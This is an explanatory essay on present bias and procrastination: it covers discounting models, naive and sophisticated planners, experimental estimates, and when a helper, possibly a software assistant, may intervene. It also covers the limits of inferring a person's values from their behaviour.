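# Deciding whether to intervene when someone procrastinates or gives in to temptation

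## The helper's problem and the terms it needs

People often decide to do one thing and then do another when the time comes, even though they have learned nothing new. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) introduces it with procrastination, in which a person puts a job off until tomorrow and then, when tomorrow comes, puts it off again. Giving in to temptation has the same form, except that the person brings a pleasure forward instead of putting a chore off. Often someone else could intervene and has to decide whether to do so.

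A user plans on Monday to write a report on Friday. On Friday the report still matters, the day is free and the user feels fine, but they have started watching a film. When a helper brings up the report, the user asks to be left alone. The user is the person whose choices are at issue, and the helper is anyone who can act on the user's situation: a friend down the hall, a therapist, an employer, or a software assistant that can block the film. Should the helper go away, say something more, or turn the film off? In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) treated this as a matter of taking sides. He asked "how do we decide which side we are on?" when someone asks today for help in restraining them later, and later objects.

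Before deciding whether to intervene, the helper needs to work out what the user would do if left alone, because a user who will switch the film off at noon and write all afternoon needs no help. If the user is going to lose the day, the helper needs to know why. Perhaps the deadline moved on Thursday, or the user has concluded that the report isn't worth writing, and neither of those is a lapse. If it is a lapse, the helper still needs a standard for what is good for the user, because the user judged writing better on Monday and the film better on Friday, and nobody has settled which judgement expresses what the user truly wants. Even a helper who is sure that writing would be better may not be entitled to force it, so the helper needs to work out what is permissible before choosing an action, which could be anything from a reminder to a locked screen. The helper should also check their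 own judgement before acting, since they may have misread the user or may simply want the report.

### Changes of mood that need no helper

Most changes in what people want are harmless. Schelling mentions people who like different foods at breakfast and at dinner, or who want music at one hour and conversation at another. Someone who books a ski holiday eight months ahead tries to choose what he will want next winter. His summer and winter wishes may compete for the same money, but he doesn't try in one season to frustrate what he wants in the other.

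Schelling describes a hotel guest who expects to want to watch the late film on television tonight. Ordinarily, a guest who expects this makes sure his room has a television. Another guest with the same expectation asks for a room without one for that very reason; Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the television disconnected. The two guests differ in whether, when they check in, they want to satisfy the evening's wish or frustrate it. A person whose tastes merely vary has no reason to pay to lose an option.

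This is a good test for a helper, but it only identifies people who foresee their own lapse. A guest who feels certain that he will be asleep by ten takes whatever room is free and then sits up until two. His booking looks the same as that of a man with no problem. Schelling builds foresight into his definition (the person knows, while planning, that he will later choose otherwise), so his clearest cases leave out the people who may need a helper most. For them, the helper has to ask instead what they would have requested at the desk had they known how the evening would go.

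The guest's "earlier self" and "later self" are the same man, described by what he prefers at each time. Schelling claims only that people act as if two selves took turns in command, though he also thinks that in these cases no inner referee decides between them.

### How discounting leads to broken plans

A preference can flip when nothing has happened except that a few days have passed. The usual explanation starts from discounting, which means giving an experience less weight the further in the future it is.

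Under exponential discounting, every period of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, δ (delta), so something *d* periods away counts for δ^d of its full value. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the discount depends on how far away a date is, only a constant rate lets a person reconsider a plan at every moment and keep confirming it. In his illustration, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. So impatience alone doesn't break plans. A user with a low δ may care very little about next month, but the plan they make on Monday will already reflect that.

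Psychologists have favoured a hyperbolic rule, in which a reward at delay d has weight 1/(1 + kd) and k sets the steepness. The curve drops fast at first and then flattens out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the rule with k equal to 1 and a choice between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later. If the 100 dollars are available today, they count for 100, while 110 tomorrow counts for 110/2, or 55, so the user takes the 100. If both payments are thirty days further away, the 100 dollars count for 100/31, about 3.23, and the 110 for 110/32, about 3.44, so the user prefers to wait for the larger sum. When day thirty arrives, the 100 dollars are immediate and the user takes this smaller, earlier payment, called the smaller-sooner reward, despite having preferred the larger one for most of the month.

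The third rule, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, keeps the exponential part and adds one further penalty, β (beta), on everything that is not now:

U = u(now) + β(δu(next) + δ²u(after) + ...)

Here u is the enjoyment in a period minus any effort, and U is the value the user places on the whole stream at the moment of choice. When β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the user has present bias, which means they give extra weight to whatever happens now, and a plan looks worse when the time comes to carry it out. The table applies all three rules to the same two payments, with a deliberately severe δ in the first row.

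| Rule | 100 today | 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + d) | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

The exponential user is very impatient and takes the 100 dollars both times. Only the other two change their minds.

The Friday case works the same way. Suppose that writing takes 6 units of effort on Friday and brings 10 units of benefit the week after, with β at one half and δ at 1. On Monday, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and writing is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = 2. The user plans to write. On Friday, the effort is immediate and β no longer shrinks it, so writing is worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1, and the user watches the film instead. A user with a β above 0.6 would have written.

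It matters to a helper which of the two inconsistent rules is right, because they predict the change of heart at different times. Under the hyperbolic rule in the table, the two payments are equally attractive when the 100 dollars are still nine days away, and from then on the user prefers the smaller sum. Under the quasi-hyperbolic rule, the user sticks to the plan until the day the 100 dollars are due. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) lean towards the quasi-hyperbolic rule and believe that nearly all of the effect is a bias towards now. As evidence, they cite experiments that add a short wait to every option, so that nothing is immediate. When subjects in these experiments behave almost like exponential discounters, that is what β predicts. They concede that few studies have compared the two rules directly.

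Their argument against a purely exponential account is stronger. Someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow, and who discounts at a constant rate, would give the same day next year a weight of 0.99^365, or 0.026. That means caring roughly forty times as much about today as about that day. Nobody is that impatient over a year, so any noticeable impatience over a single day has to come from something other than a constant rate.

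The 100 and 110 dollars in the example are best read as amounts of pleasure, because discounting applies to enjoyment and effort as people experience them. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that someone who has savings or can borrow should pick whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, however strongly they prefer the present. Many subjects in money experiments don't do this, and what they are doing instead is an open question. Unpleasant work is a better test of present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that compared money and effort directly and found present bias only for effort.

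Discounting may not be the right description at all. In his 1980 essay *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling observed that discounting could explain why someone furiously scratches their hives only if their discount rate were 100 percent an hour, or a minute. He also wondered whether a man who resolves in December to run three miles before breakfast has an admirably long horizon or has forgotten how disagreeable running is. If he has forgotten, a helper who holds him to the plan is enforcing a mistaken plan.

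### What the user expects, and what the helper may do about it

A user with present bias may or may not know about it. A naive user wrongly expects to follow their plans later, while a sophisticated user correctly predicts their later choices. Evans and colleagues give the example of two walkers with the same tastes, both heading for a vegetarian café. The naive one takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop. The sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid it. Other people know they have the bias but underestimate it. Sarver's lecture slides, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024), describe them with a second number, the β that the user expects to have in future. This number equals the true β for a sophisticated user and 1 for a fully naive one.

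The naive user fully expects to write on Friday, so on Monday they see no need to ask the helper for anything. The sophisticated user may ask the helper to hold them to their plan, or may set up a commitment device. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines this as any arrangement a person enters into to make their own plans easier to fulfil, which is broad enough to include a note on the fridge. In the narrower sense that matters most to a helper, the user removes some of their own later options or makes them harder or more expensive to choose. Schelling had heard of an example, a company dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at half past nine, soon after breakfast, and served nothing else at noon. Under either definition the user must make the arrangement themselves, so if they arrange on Monday for the film site to be blocked on Friday, the block is a commitment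 device, but it isn't one if the helper installs it uninvited.

A welfare standard specifies which of the user's choices or judgements measure what is good for them. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have not agreed on one. They favour the long-run standard, which evaluates outcomes as if β were 1. In the Friday example, writing is then worth 10 − 6 = 4, so by this standard the user ought to write. An older standard counts a change as an improvement only if it is no worse by the user's preferences at any date. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two standards often agree. They disagree here because writing is worth −1 by the user's preferences on Friday, so the older standard cannot recommend it.

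Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, without their present consent, for their own good. Turning off the film on Friday over the user's protest is paternalistic even if the user begged for it on Monday, because the user doesn't consent on Friday. Monday's request may justify the interference, but the act is still paternalistic. An employer who turns off the film because a client is waiting for the report is not being paternalistic, because the reason isn't the user's own good. Strotz raised the difficulty early, asking at which date the right to choose belongs to people if society values letting them choose for themselves. He tentatively answered that people should be trusted to make decisions about their own future, so long as the dates in question were not close at hand.

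### Where the ideas come from

Economists had long noticed that people neglect the future. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, quotes Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that future feelings ought to move us as strongly as present ones, allowing for uncertainty, but that no human mind works this way. In 1956, Strotz added that this neglect could lead people to act against their own plans. He wrote that they could cope by binding themselves in advance or by making only plans they would actually follow. He used the first method himself, taking his annual salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, although he admitted he could have used the interest.

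Ainslie, a psychiatrist, studied the problem in the laboratory. His 1974 paper, *Impulse control in pigeons*, describes an experiment in which birds got a little food at once if they pecked a key and more food later if they held off. Most of them pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. He then added a key of another colour, which the birds could peck beforehand to stop the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten pecked it consistently, and they left it alone when it had no such effect. Three birds are not many, but they show that an animal can learn to limit its own later choices without any theory of its own weakness. Schelling, who came to the subject from the study of bargaining and conflict, proposed the name "egonomics" for the art of managing oneself, but it did not catch on.

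The β and δ formula comes from Phelps and Pollak, who used it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person at different times to study saving, and called it quasi-hyperbolic. Pensions, houses and other assets that are hard to sell made up more than two thirds of what American households owned at the end of 1994, and he argued that such assets protect people from their own later spending. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that these assets also earn higher returns, so a naive saver might well hold them too, which makes the figure weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), they worked out how differently naive and sophisticated people behave when they have one task and can choose when to do it.

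Evans and his colleagues later applied these models to machine learning programs that infer what people value from what they do. They worried that such a program could misjudge someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. If the program assumes that each choice is roughly the best one by the smoker's own values, it could predict very well whether the person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what they value.

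## Predicting what the user will do without help

A helper who knows a user's β, and knows what the user expects of themselves, can often work out when the user will act. Rabin and O'Donoghue illustrate this with a user who goes to the cinema every Saturday but must skip one of the next four Saturdays to write a report on time. The films get better each week, from a mediocre one to a good one, a great one, and finally one with Johnny Depp. By missing them, the user would lose 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of enjoyment respectively. The report earns the same reward whichever Saturday it is written, and the reward comes later, so only the lost enjoyment affects the timing. The user's β is one half and δ is 1.

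### Four Saturdays

A user without present bias counts all four films at their full value and writes in week 1, missing a film worth 3 units. A user with present bias counts today's film at its full value but later films at half.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Naive user compares it with | Sophisticated user compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (writing in week 2): waits | 2.5 (writing in week 2): waits |
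| 2 | 5 | 4 (writing in week 3): waits | 6.5 (writing in week 4): writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (writing in week 4): waits | 6.5 (writing in week 4): would wait |
| 4 | 13 | must write | would have to write |

For three Saturdays in a row, the naive user sincerely intends to write the report the following Saturday, and so ends up missing the Depp film. The sophisticated user reasons backwards from the deadline. They know that in week 3 they would choose the great film over the report, so putting it off in week 2 means writing in week 4. Even at half weight, writing in week 4 counts as a loss of 6.5, compared with 5 for writing in week 2, so they write in week 2. They can foresee this in week 1, so they feel safe going to the cinema then.

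The naive user writes in week 1 if β is 0.6 or higher, since 0.6 × 5 = 3, and in week 4 if β is any lower. A helper therefore only needs to know whether β is below 0.6 here, not its exact value.

Users who only partly foresee their own procrastination are harder to predict. Sarver works through the same example for a user whose β is one half but who expects it to be higher in future. If they expect 0.61, they write in week 2. If they expect 0.62, they write in week 1, because they now foresee skipping week 2 and writing in week 3, and half of 8 is more than 3. If they expect 0.63, they keep expecting to write the following week and finish in week 4. A helper can't know a user's expectations that precisely. Sarver finds the sophisticated user's alternation between acting and waiting a little strange, and attributes it partly to the fixed horizon and the absence of uncertainty. He points to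 a later model by Carroll and colleagues that drops the fixed horizon, adds uncertainty, and predicts steadier behaviour.

For a single task, predictions of the order in which different types of user will act are more reliable than predictions of the exact dates. Rabin and O'Donoghue prove that a naive user never does an unpleasant task earlier than an unbiased one would, and that a sophisticated user never acts later than a naive one with the same β. A sophisticated user may act before the unbiased one. In another of their examples, a user would write a better paper on Saturday but writes it on Friday night because they expect that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday.

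### Why a mild bias can be expensive

A β of one half is severe, but a much weaker bias can do as much harm if the user is naive. When the reward is constant, a naive user puts the task off whenever the effort it will take next week is less than 1/β times the effort it takes this week. At a β of 0.9, that means any increase of less than about 11 percent. If the effort grows by 10 percent a week, the user delays every week. Each delay makes the user only slightly worse off, but after 24 delays the task takes nearly ten times as much effort as it did at the start. A sophisticated user with the same β correctly predicts when they would do the task if they delayed, and delays only if the effort required then is less than about 11 percent above today's.

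Rabin and O'Donoghue's general result assumes that no reward or cost exceeds the same fixed cap. However close β is to 1, a naive user can lose almost twice the cap under some schedule of rewards and costs, because they miss a reward near the cap and also incur a cost near it. The sophisticated user's largest possible loss approaches zero as β approaches 1.

Rabin and O'Donoghue argue that people can know they are generally too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one. They therefore doubt that the objection that nobody stays naive through 24 broken plans settles the matter, though they see some merit in it. Their argument seems right, so a helper shouldn't treat a user's general admission ("I always leave things late") as a forecast for the task at hand.

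### When foresight makes a user give in sooner

Pleasant activities reverse the advantage. Suppose that the user has a coupon for one film over the same four Saturdays and can't afford to pay for another. The films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the user, who enjoys the reward immediately. An unbiased user waits for the last one, a Depp film. A naive user plans to do the same and skips the first two films, but uses the coupon in week 3, when that week's film is worth 8 and the Depp film, discounted by half because it is still a week away, is worth 6.5.

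The sophisticated user does worse. They know they would give in during week 3, so in week 2 they would compare 5 now with half of 8 later and take the 5. In week 1, waiting is therefore worth only half of 5 to them, and they spend the coupon on the mediocre film. The naive user's false confidence leaves them 5 units better off. Rabin and O'Donoghue suspect that a little uncertainty might interrupt this chain of reasoning, but they leave the question open.

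Foresight can sometimes help with pleasures, too. A sophisticated user may take something smaller and safer first to avoid a later temptation with a large delayed cost. Foresight also helps when a user has two coupons to use on separate Saturdays and three weekly films to choose from, worth 6, 11 and 21. The naive user spends both coupons in the first two weeks. The sophisticated user skips the first film, because having only two Saturdays left for two coupons forces them to save one for the best film. To predict whether self-knowledge will protect a user, a helper needs to look at the whole schedule.

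### More options and longer projects

In the report example, the user only has to decide when to write. Often the user must also decide what to do, and *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) found that an extra option can lead someone who would have acted to never act. The user plans to do whichever task has the largest long-run benefit, but whether they ever do it depends on how much immediate effort it takes compared with how much they would lose by a short delay.

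Suppose β is 0.9 and ordinary discounting is negligible. A simple savings plan costs 5 units of effort to set up and brings 1 unit a day from then on. Postponing it by a day makes the effort feel 0.5 units smaller but loses a day's benefit, which counts for 0.9, so the user sets it up today. If there is also a better plan that costs 20 units of effort to research and brings 2 units a day, the user chooses that one instead. But postponing it makes the effort feel 2 units smaller and loses only 1.8, so a naive user puts it off today, and again tomorrow, and ends up with no plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of an employee who would join a company pension scheme at once if it had a single investment option, but who puts off joining when it has several.

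Users can delay important goals more than minor ones, because higher stakes encourage more ambitious plans, which take more effort to carry out. This happens only when the user is present-biased, somewhat naive about that bias, and able to choose between tasks. If any of these conditions is missing, raising the benefits makes the user more likely to act. Even so, a helper can't assume that a user will do something just because it matters.

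On long projects, procrastination can also waste work already done. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, consider a project with two stages that brings no benefit until both are complete. Users are most likely to stall at the stage that takes more effort. If that is the first stage, a naive user may never begin. If it is the second, they may start the project and then stop, wasting the work they did on the first. For a given total effort, the risk of delay is lowest when the stages take equal effort.

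Naive users tend to choose badly when they divide the work themselves. If a job needs twelve hours over two days, with no more than eight hours on either, the bias that causes procrastination makes it attractive to work four hours now and eight later, which is the split most likely to leave the job half-finished. A fully sophisticated user doesn't start a project they won't finish.

### Mapping a whole task

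In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) model all of these cases by drawing a task as a graph. Each point is a stage of progress, and each arrow is a possible next step, labeled with the effort it takes. At every point, the naive user adds the full effort of the next step to β times the effort of everything after it, takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, and then recalculates.

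In the first example, β is one half and three routes lead to the goal. The steps take 16, 2 and 2 units of effort on the first route, 8, 8 and 8 on the second, and 8, 2 and 16 on the third. The second and third routes share their first step. At the start, the routes seem to take 18, 16 and 17 units, so the user plans to take the second. After the first step, the remaining 8 and 8 seem to take 12 units, while the third route's 2 and 16 seem to take 10. The user switches to the third route, which takes 26 units in total, when the first would have taken 20.

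Once the model includes a reward for finishing and lets the user quit, it predicts that the user will start some tasks and then abandon them. Suppose a task has two steps that take 1 and 4 units of effort, the reward is worth 7, and β is still one half. At the start, the total effort seems to be 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward seems worth 3.5, so the user begins. At the second step, the effort is 4 and the reward still seems worth only 3.5, so the user quits, having wasted 1 unit of effort. The student in Kleinberg and Oren's example fails in much the same way. She has three weeks to do two small projects, leaves both to the last week because doing two at once seems tolerable in advance, and then drops the course.

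A naive user's loss on the way to a goal they have to reach can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the effort of finishing directly rises at each stage by a factor below 1/β, the user always prefers to take one more effortless step and finish from there. With β at one half and a factor of 1.5, ten delays multiply the effort by almost 58. The report example is a short version of this pattern, since each delay less than doubles the effort.

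Kleinberg and Oren also prove that every task with losses on this scale contains a large copy of the same pattern, a long run of points from which the user could finish but moves on. They conjectured that this pattern was the worst possible case, and *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirmed it. These worst-case results don't show how common such tasks are, but they suggest that a helper look for jobs the user could finish at any time and that get slightly harder with each delay.

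A rough estimate of β may be enough to predict which route a naive user will take through a task, because as β runs from 0 to 1, naive users can follow no more distinct routes than the task has arrows.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) extends the model to users who foresee their bias. On any task with costs, a fully sophisticated user incurs at most 1/β times the minimum cost. Someone who underestimates their bias even slightly has no such guarantee, and on some tasks can do as badly as a fully naive user. Overestimating it is much safer. When the aim is to collect rewards, the ranking reverses, because naive users always get at least a fraction β of the best total, while sophisticated users can end up with an exponentially small share. In the coupon example, the naive user gets 8 out of a possible 13 and the sophisticated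 user gets only 3.

Present bias may not be the only bias affecting what the user does. Many people also hate to waste effort they have already spent, and Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017) show in *Planning with Multiple Biases* that this can lead someone to finish a project they would otherwise abandon. In their example, a student needs to complete three assignments in four weeks and reaches the last week with two still to do. With present bias alone, the student drops the class. If the student also has a strong enough dislike of wasting the first assignment, they finish, although a student who foresaw both biases would never have enrolled. A helper who knew only the student's β would have wrongly predicted that they would drop the class.

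### How strong the bias is in experiments

*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015), an experiment with both money and effort, is one reason to measure present bias with work. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) tested how well people foresee their own present bias. They asked participants how many tedious tasks they would do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates, and had them predict their own later choices. Participants chose less work than they had predicted.

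In a 2026 experiment, Cerrone and co-authors measured both the bias and the forecasts. They recruited 138 people online, of whom 115 completed all three consecutive days. Participants chose how many transcription jobs to do that day or on a later day, at 1 to 9 pence a job, and predicted some of their future choices. All the pay arrived on the third day, so the experimenters could vary whether the work was immediate separately from whether the pay was, which earlier designs had not done.

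Participants chose about 14 percent fewer tasks when the work was for the same day, but predicted they would choose only about 10 percent fewer. Estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the statistical model, while the β that participants expected of themselves ranged from 0.80 to 0.88. For money, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 1.09, statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. The authors also cite a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, in which studies of money often find no significant present bias on average, while studies of effort tend to find some.

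So the typical participant foresaw much, but not all, of their bias. An outsider may foresee more of it. Cerrone and co-authors cite Fedyk (2024), who found that participants were more aware of other people's present bias than of their own.

These numbers come from short typing jobs for small sums and may understate the bias in ordinary life. In Cerrone's experiment, as in many others, a random draw decided which of a participant's choices counted, so participants could not be sure that any one choice would lead to work. To test whether this uncertainty matters, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain.

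Taken at face value, the measured values change the forecast for the report. A naive user with a β of 0.75 writes in week 1, because missing next week's film feels like a loss of 3.75, compared with 3 for missing today's. The original losses rise too steeply for this user to delay, but they would delay if the losses rose more slowly. Suppose the losses on the four Saturdays are 3, 3.9, 5 and 6.5, and the user expects a β of 0.84 in future, near the middle of the measured range. Each week, waiting one more week feels like the smaller loss, and the user wrongly expects to write then. They finish in week 4 and lose more than twice what they would have lost in week 1. The same happens to this user whenever the loss rises by between 19 and 33 percent a week.

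## Telling a bias from a good reason or a change of mind

Suppose that on Friday, as predicted, the user who planned to write the report is watching the film instead. Present bias would produce this, but so would several other causes, and the right response depends on which one it is. The table lists the main possible causes and, for each, something else the helper would expect to see.

| Explanation | What happened on Friday | What else the helper would expect |
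|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The report still seems worthwhile, but the effort is now immediate | The user plans to write next Friday instead |
| Change of values | The user no longer cares about what the report was for | The user has no plans to write on any other day |
| New information | The client cancelled, or the deadline moved | The user would have planned differently on Monday had they known |
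| A passing high cost | The user slept badly | The user writes once rested, without any help |
| False belief | The user thinks the report takes two hours, but it takes eight | The user changes course when someone corrects them |
| Poor foresight | The user has only a vague picture of what the report will bring | The user's plans become steadier with practice at similar tasks |
| Chance | The user clicked on the film without much thought | The user sometimes departs from plans in the other direction too |

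Blocking the film might help a present-biased user, but it would force pointless work on a user whose client has cancelled. A user who is wrong about how long the work will take only needs a correct estimate. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same user.

### What the date of completion reveals

A helper usually can't diagnose procrastination from timing alone, because they see when someone acted but not what the person would have given up by acting earlier. Researchers have nonetheless relied on timing, for example by classifying people who chose their health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators. In the report example, a naive user who writes in week 4 must have a β below 0.6, but the helper can infer this only because they know what each film is worth to the user.

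Users without any bias also wait, because tomorrow may be a better day for the job. Suppose a user must do a job within five days, and the net payoff on each day is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. A user who reaches day five has to do the job that day, and gets 0 on average. On day four they therefore do it only if that day's payoff is above 0, which happens half the time. This choice makes reaching day four worth 0.25 on average, so on day three they hold out for more than 0.25, and on days one and two they hold out for even more. The chance that they do the job, if they haven't already done it, rises from 26 percent on day one to 30, 38, 50 and then 100 percent, which looks like procrastination even though the user has no bias.

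A smaller example shows why a helper can't tell a biased user from an unbiased one. Over many weeks, a user has a job to do on Monday or Tuesday, and does it on Monday half the time. The user might have no bias, and the job might take 4 units of effort on good days and 8 on bad ones, equally often. Waiting until Tuesday then means 6 units on average, so they act on a good Monday and wait on a bad one. Or the job might take 2 or 10 units, and the user's β might be one half. The 6 units expected on Tuesday then feel like 3, so they make the same choices. In both cases the job's effort averages 6 units across good and bad days, and the record of dates looks the same.

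Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that the problem is general, even when the observer knows the exact probability that the user finishes on each day and every day's payoff comes independently from the same distribution. Under these conditions, a user with any β and δ is at least as likely to finish on each remaining day as on the day before. Conversely, for any β and δ and any series of probabilities that never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of payoffs would make a user with those values finish with exactly those probabilities. The proof covers fully sophisticated and fully naive users. It doesn't extend to partly naive users, though Heidhues and Strack doubt that they are any different.

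They illustrate this with a parking fine that is due within ten days and costs another 5 dollars if paid late. They compare an unbiased driver with a sophisticated one whose β is 0.7 and whose costs vary more. The two drivers' chances of paying differ by less than 1 percent each day.

Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs, but that assumption can determine the answer. Heidhues and Strack imagined an analyst studying the five-day job above who knows the exact probabilities and the mean and spread of the payoffs, and guesses only the shape of the distribution. The analyst's estimate of β ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 depending on the guess, when the true value was 1. Some of the wrong shapes fitted so closely that the analyst would have had no sign they were wrong.

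Present bias may still be common, but a record of late finishes is poor evidence for it unless the helper also knows what the days were like. If the user let three free and restful afternoons go by, it is much less likely that they delayed because they were temporarily busy or tired.

### Patient people who look impatient

Even when the costs haven't changed, a reversal may have nothing to do with impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes people who care about the future as much as the present but see it less clearly. It compares them to a driver who thinks a pothole is small until it is too late to brake. The driver misjudged the pothole's size and didn't care less about the bump because it was in the future.

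In their model, the user imagines a future reward and forms a noisy impression, s, of what it is worth. Knowing that such impressions are unreliable, the user adjusts s towards μ, the average worth of rewards of that kind. The best estimate is

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance at delay t / true variance among such rewards)

If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, D(t) becomes 1/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic rule with α in place of k. Here α is the ratio of the two variances at a delay of one period. If α is 1 and μ is 0, a perfectly patient user choosing between a reward truly worth 100 and one truly worth 110 that comes a day later will, on average, change their mind exactly as the hyperbolic discounter did.

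Such a user doesn't want to be restrained, because they expect to be better informed when the day comes. They also behave more patiently when they have experience with that kind of choice, time to think and few distractions. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the same choice was presented as foraging. Gabaix and Laibson accept that true present bias exists alongside poor foresight, but the two call for different help. A user with poor foresight needs to see more clearly what the report will bring, and may need this help even on Friday, when the effort is plain and the benefit is still a week away.

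A person's impatience may also vary over time. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models a borrower whose discount factor changes at random between periods. The borrower plans what to do in each case and follows the plan, so their preferences are consistent over time. Competing lenders offer good terms for spending late and worse terms for spending early, and a borrower who turns out to be impatient accepts the worse terms. Earlier work had explained these penalties for early spending by present bias, but Chatterjee and Garrett find them even when borrowers correctly judge how often they will be impatient.

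Present-biased borrowers spend too early by the long-run standard, whereas borrowers in Chatterjee and Garrett's model often spend too late by their own consistent preferences. If the borrowers' beliefs in that model are correct, a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders can't make them better off. The paper is a first draft about credit, so it is only suggestive about delayed reports. Still, a user who expects to watch films instead of working one Friday in three, and does, may be following a reasonable plan.

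### Inferring values and biases together

When several explanations fit someone's choices, a helper can weigh them all. Evans and colleagues do this using Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how probable it makes the observed choices. In their method, an explanation is a complete description of a person: what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how erratic they are. For each description, a program simulates the person's planning and calculates the probability that they would make those choices.

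The program gives two main explanations for a walker who sets out for the vegetarian café but ends up in the doughnut shop. Either the walker's choices are very erratic, or the walker is naive and values the café a little more than the doughnuts. A naive walker wouldn't have headed for the café if they valued it less than the doughnuts, and would have walked past the shop if they valued the café much more.

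In a more surprising case, a person goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, yet the program gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. This is because they took a detour to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who wants the café and knows they would be tempted on the way. A version of the program that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts, and has to treat the café trip as an accident.

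Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. They present this as a match with the program, but the match is weak because the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. The program's estimate favors the café only modestly, and it rises if one assumes from the start that people are less erratic. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the method reproduces ordinary guesses about other people, which may be wrong. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

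Their other experiments show how much a diagnosis depends on what the observer already knows. People who knew that the walker had accurate information, and had seen them choose the café before, rated temptation as the best explanation for the doughnuts. Other people, who had neither piece of information, wrote their own explanations and more often suggested that the walker didn't know about a nearer branch of the doughnut shop or liked the second branch better. A helper who first meets the user on Friday lacks the same information as this second group.

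### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Evans and colleagues decide in advance which biases the program may consider. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a helper cannot learn both a person's values and their biases from behaviour without making assumptions, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation.

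They describe a person by a set of values and a "planner", a rule that turns values into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Some planner can connect any values to any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the values and just output the behaviour. The user who drops the report for the film may value the report and have present bias. Or they may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at every moment, including making the plan on Monday and breaking it on Friday. They may want the opposite of everything they do and be perfectly bad at getting it. Or they may want nothing and act from habit. All four accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the user for longer doesn't show which one is right.

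Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and the absurd accounts are very simple by this measure. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "The user wants whatever they do" adds almost nothing to that, while a realistic account has to add a great deal about how strong each bias is and when it applies. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also doesn't rule out the reverse of a sensible account, since reversing both the values and the planner takes hardly any extra code.

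The absurd accounts are provably close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture. It is supported by examples and by the long history of failed attempts to find a simple realistic account.

They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour can't supply these. They don't think this makes the task hopeless, because people often agree when they judge each other's motives and so must already share such assumptions. A helper can therefore still reach a conclusion about the Friday user, but the proof implies that part of it will come from the helper's own assumptions. Whether values inferred this way should have any authority over the user is a separate question.

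### How far modest assumptions go

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and ask how little an observer has to assume. They first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That is not enough, because the person could still want the opposite of what they do and be consistently, perfectly bad at getting it. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

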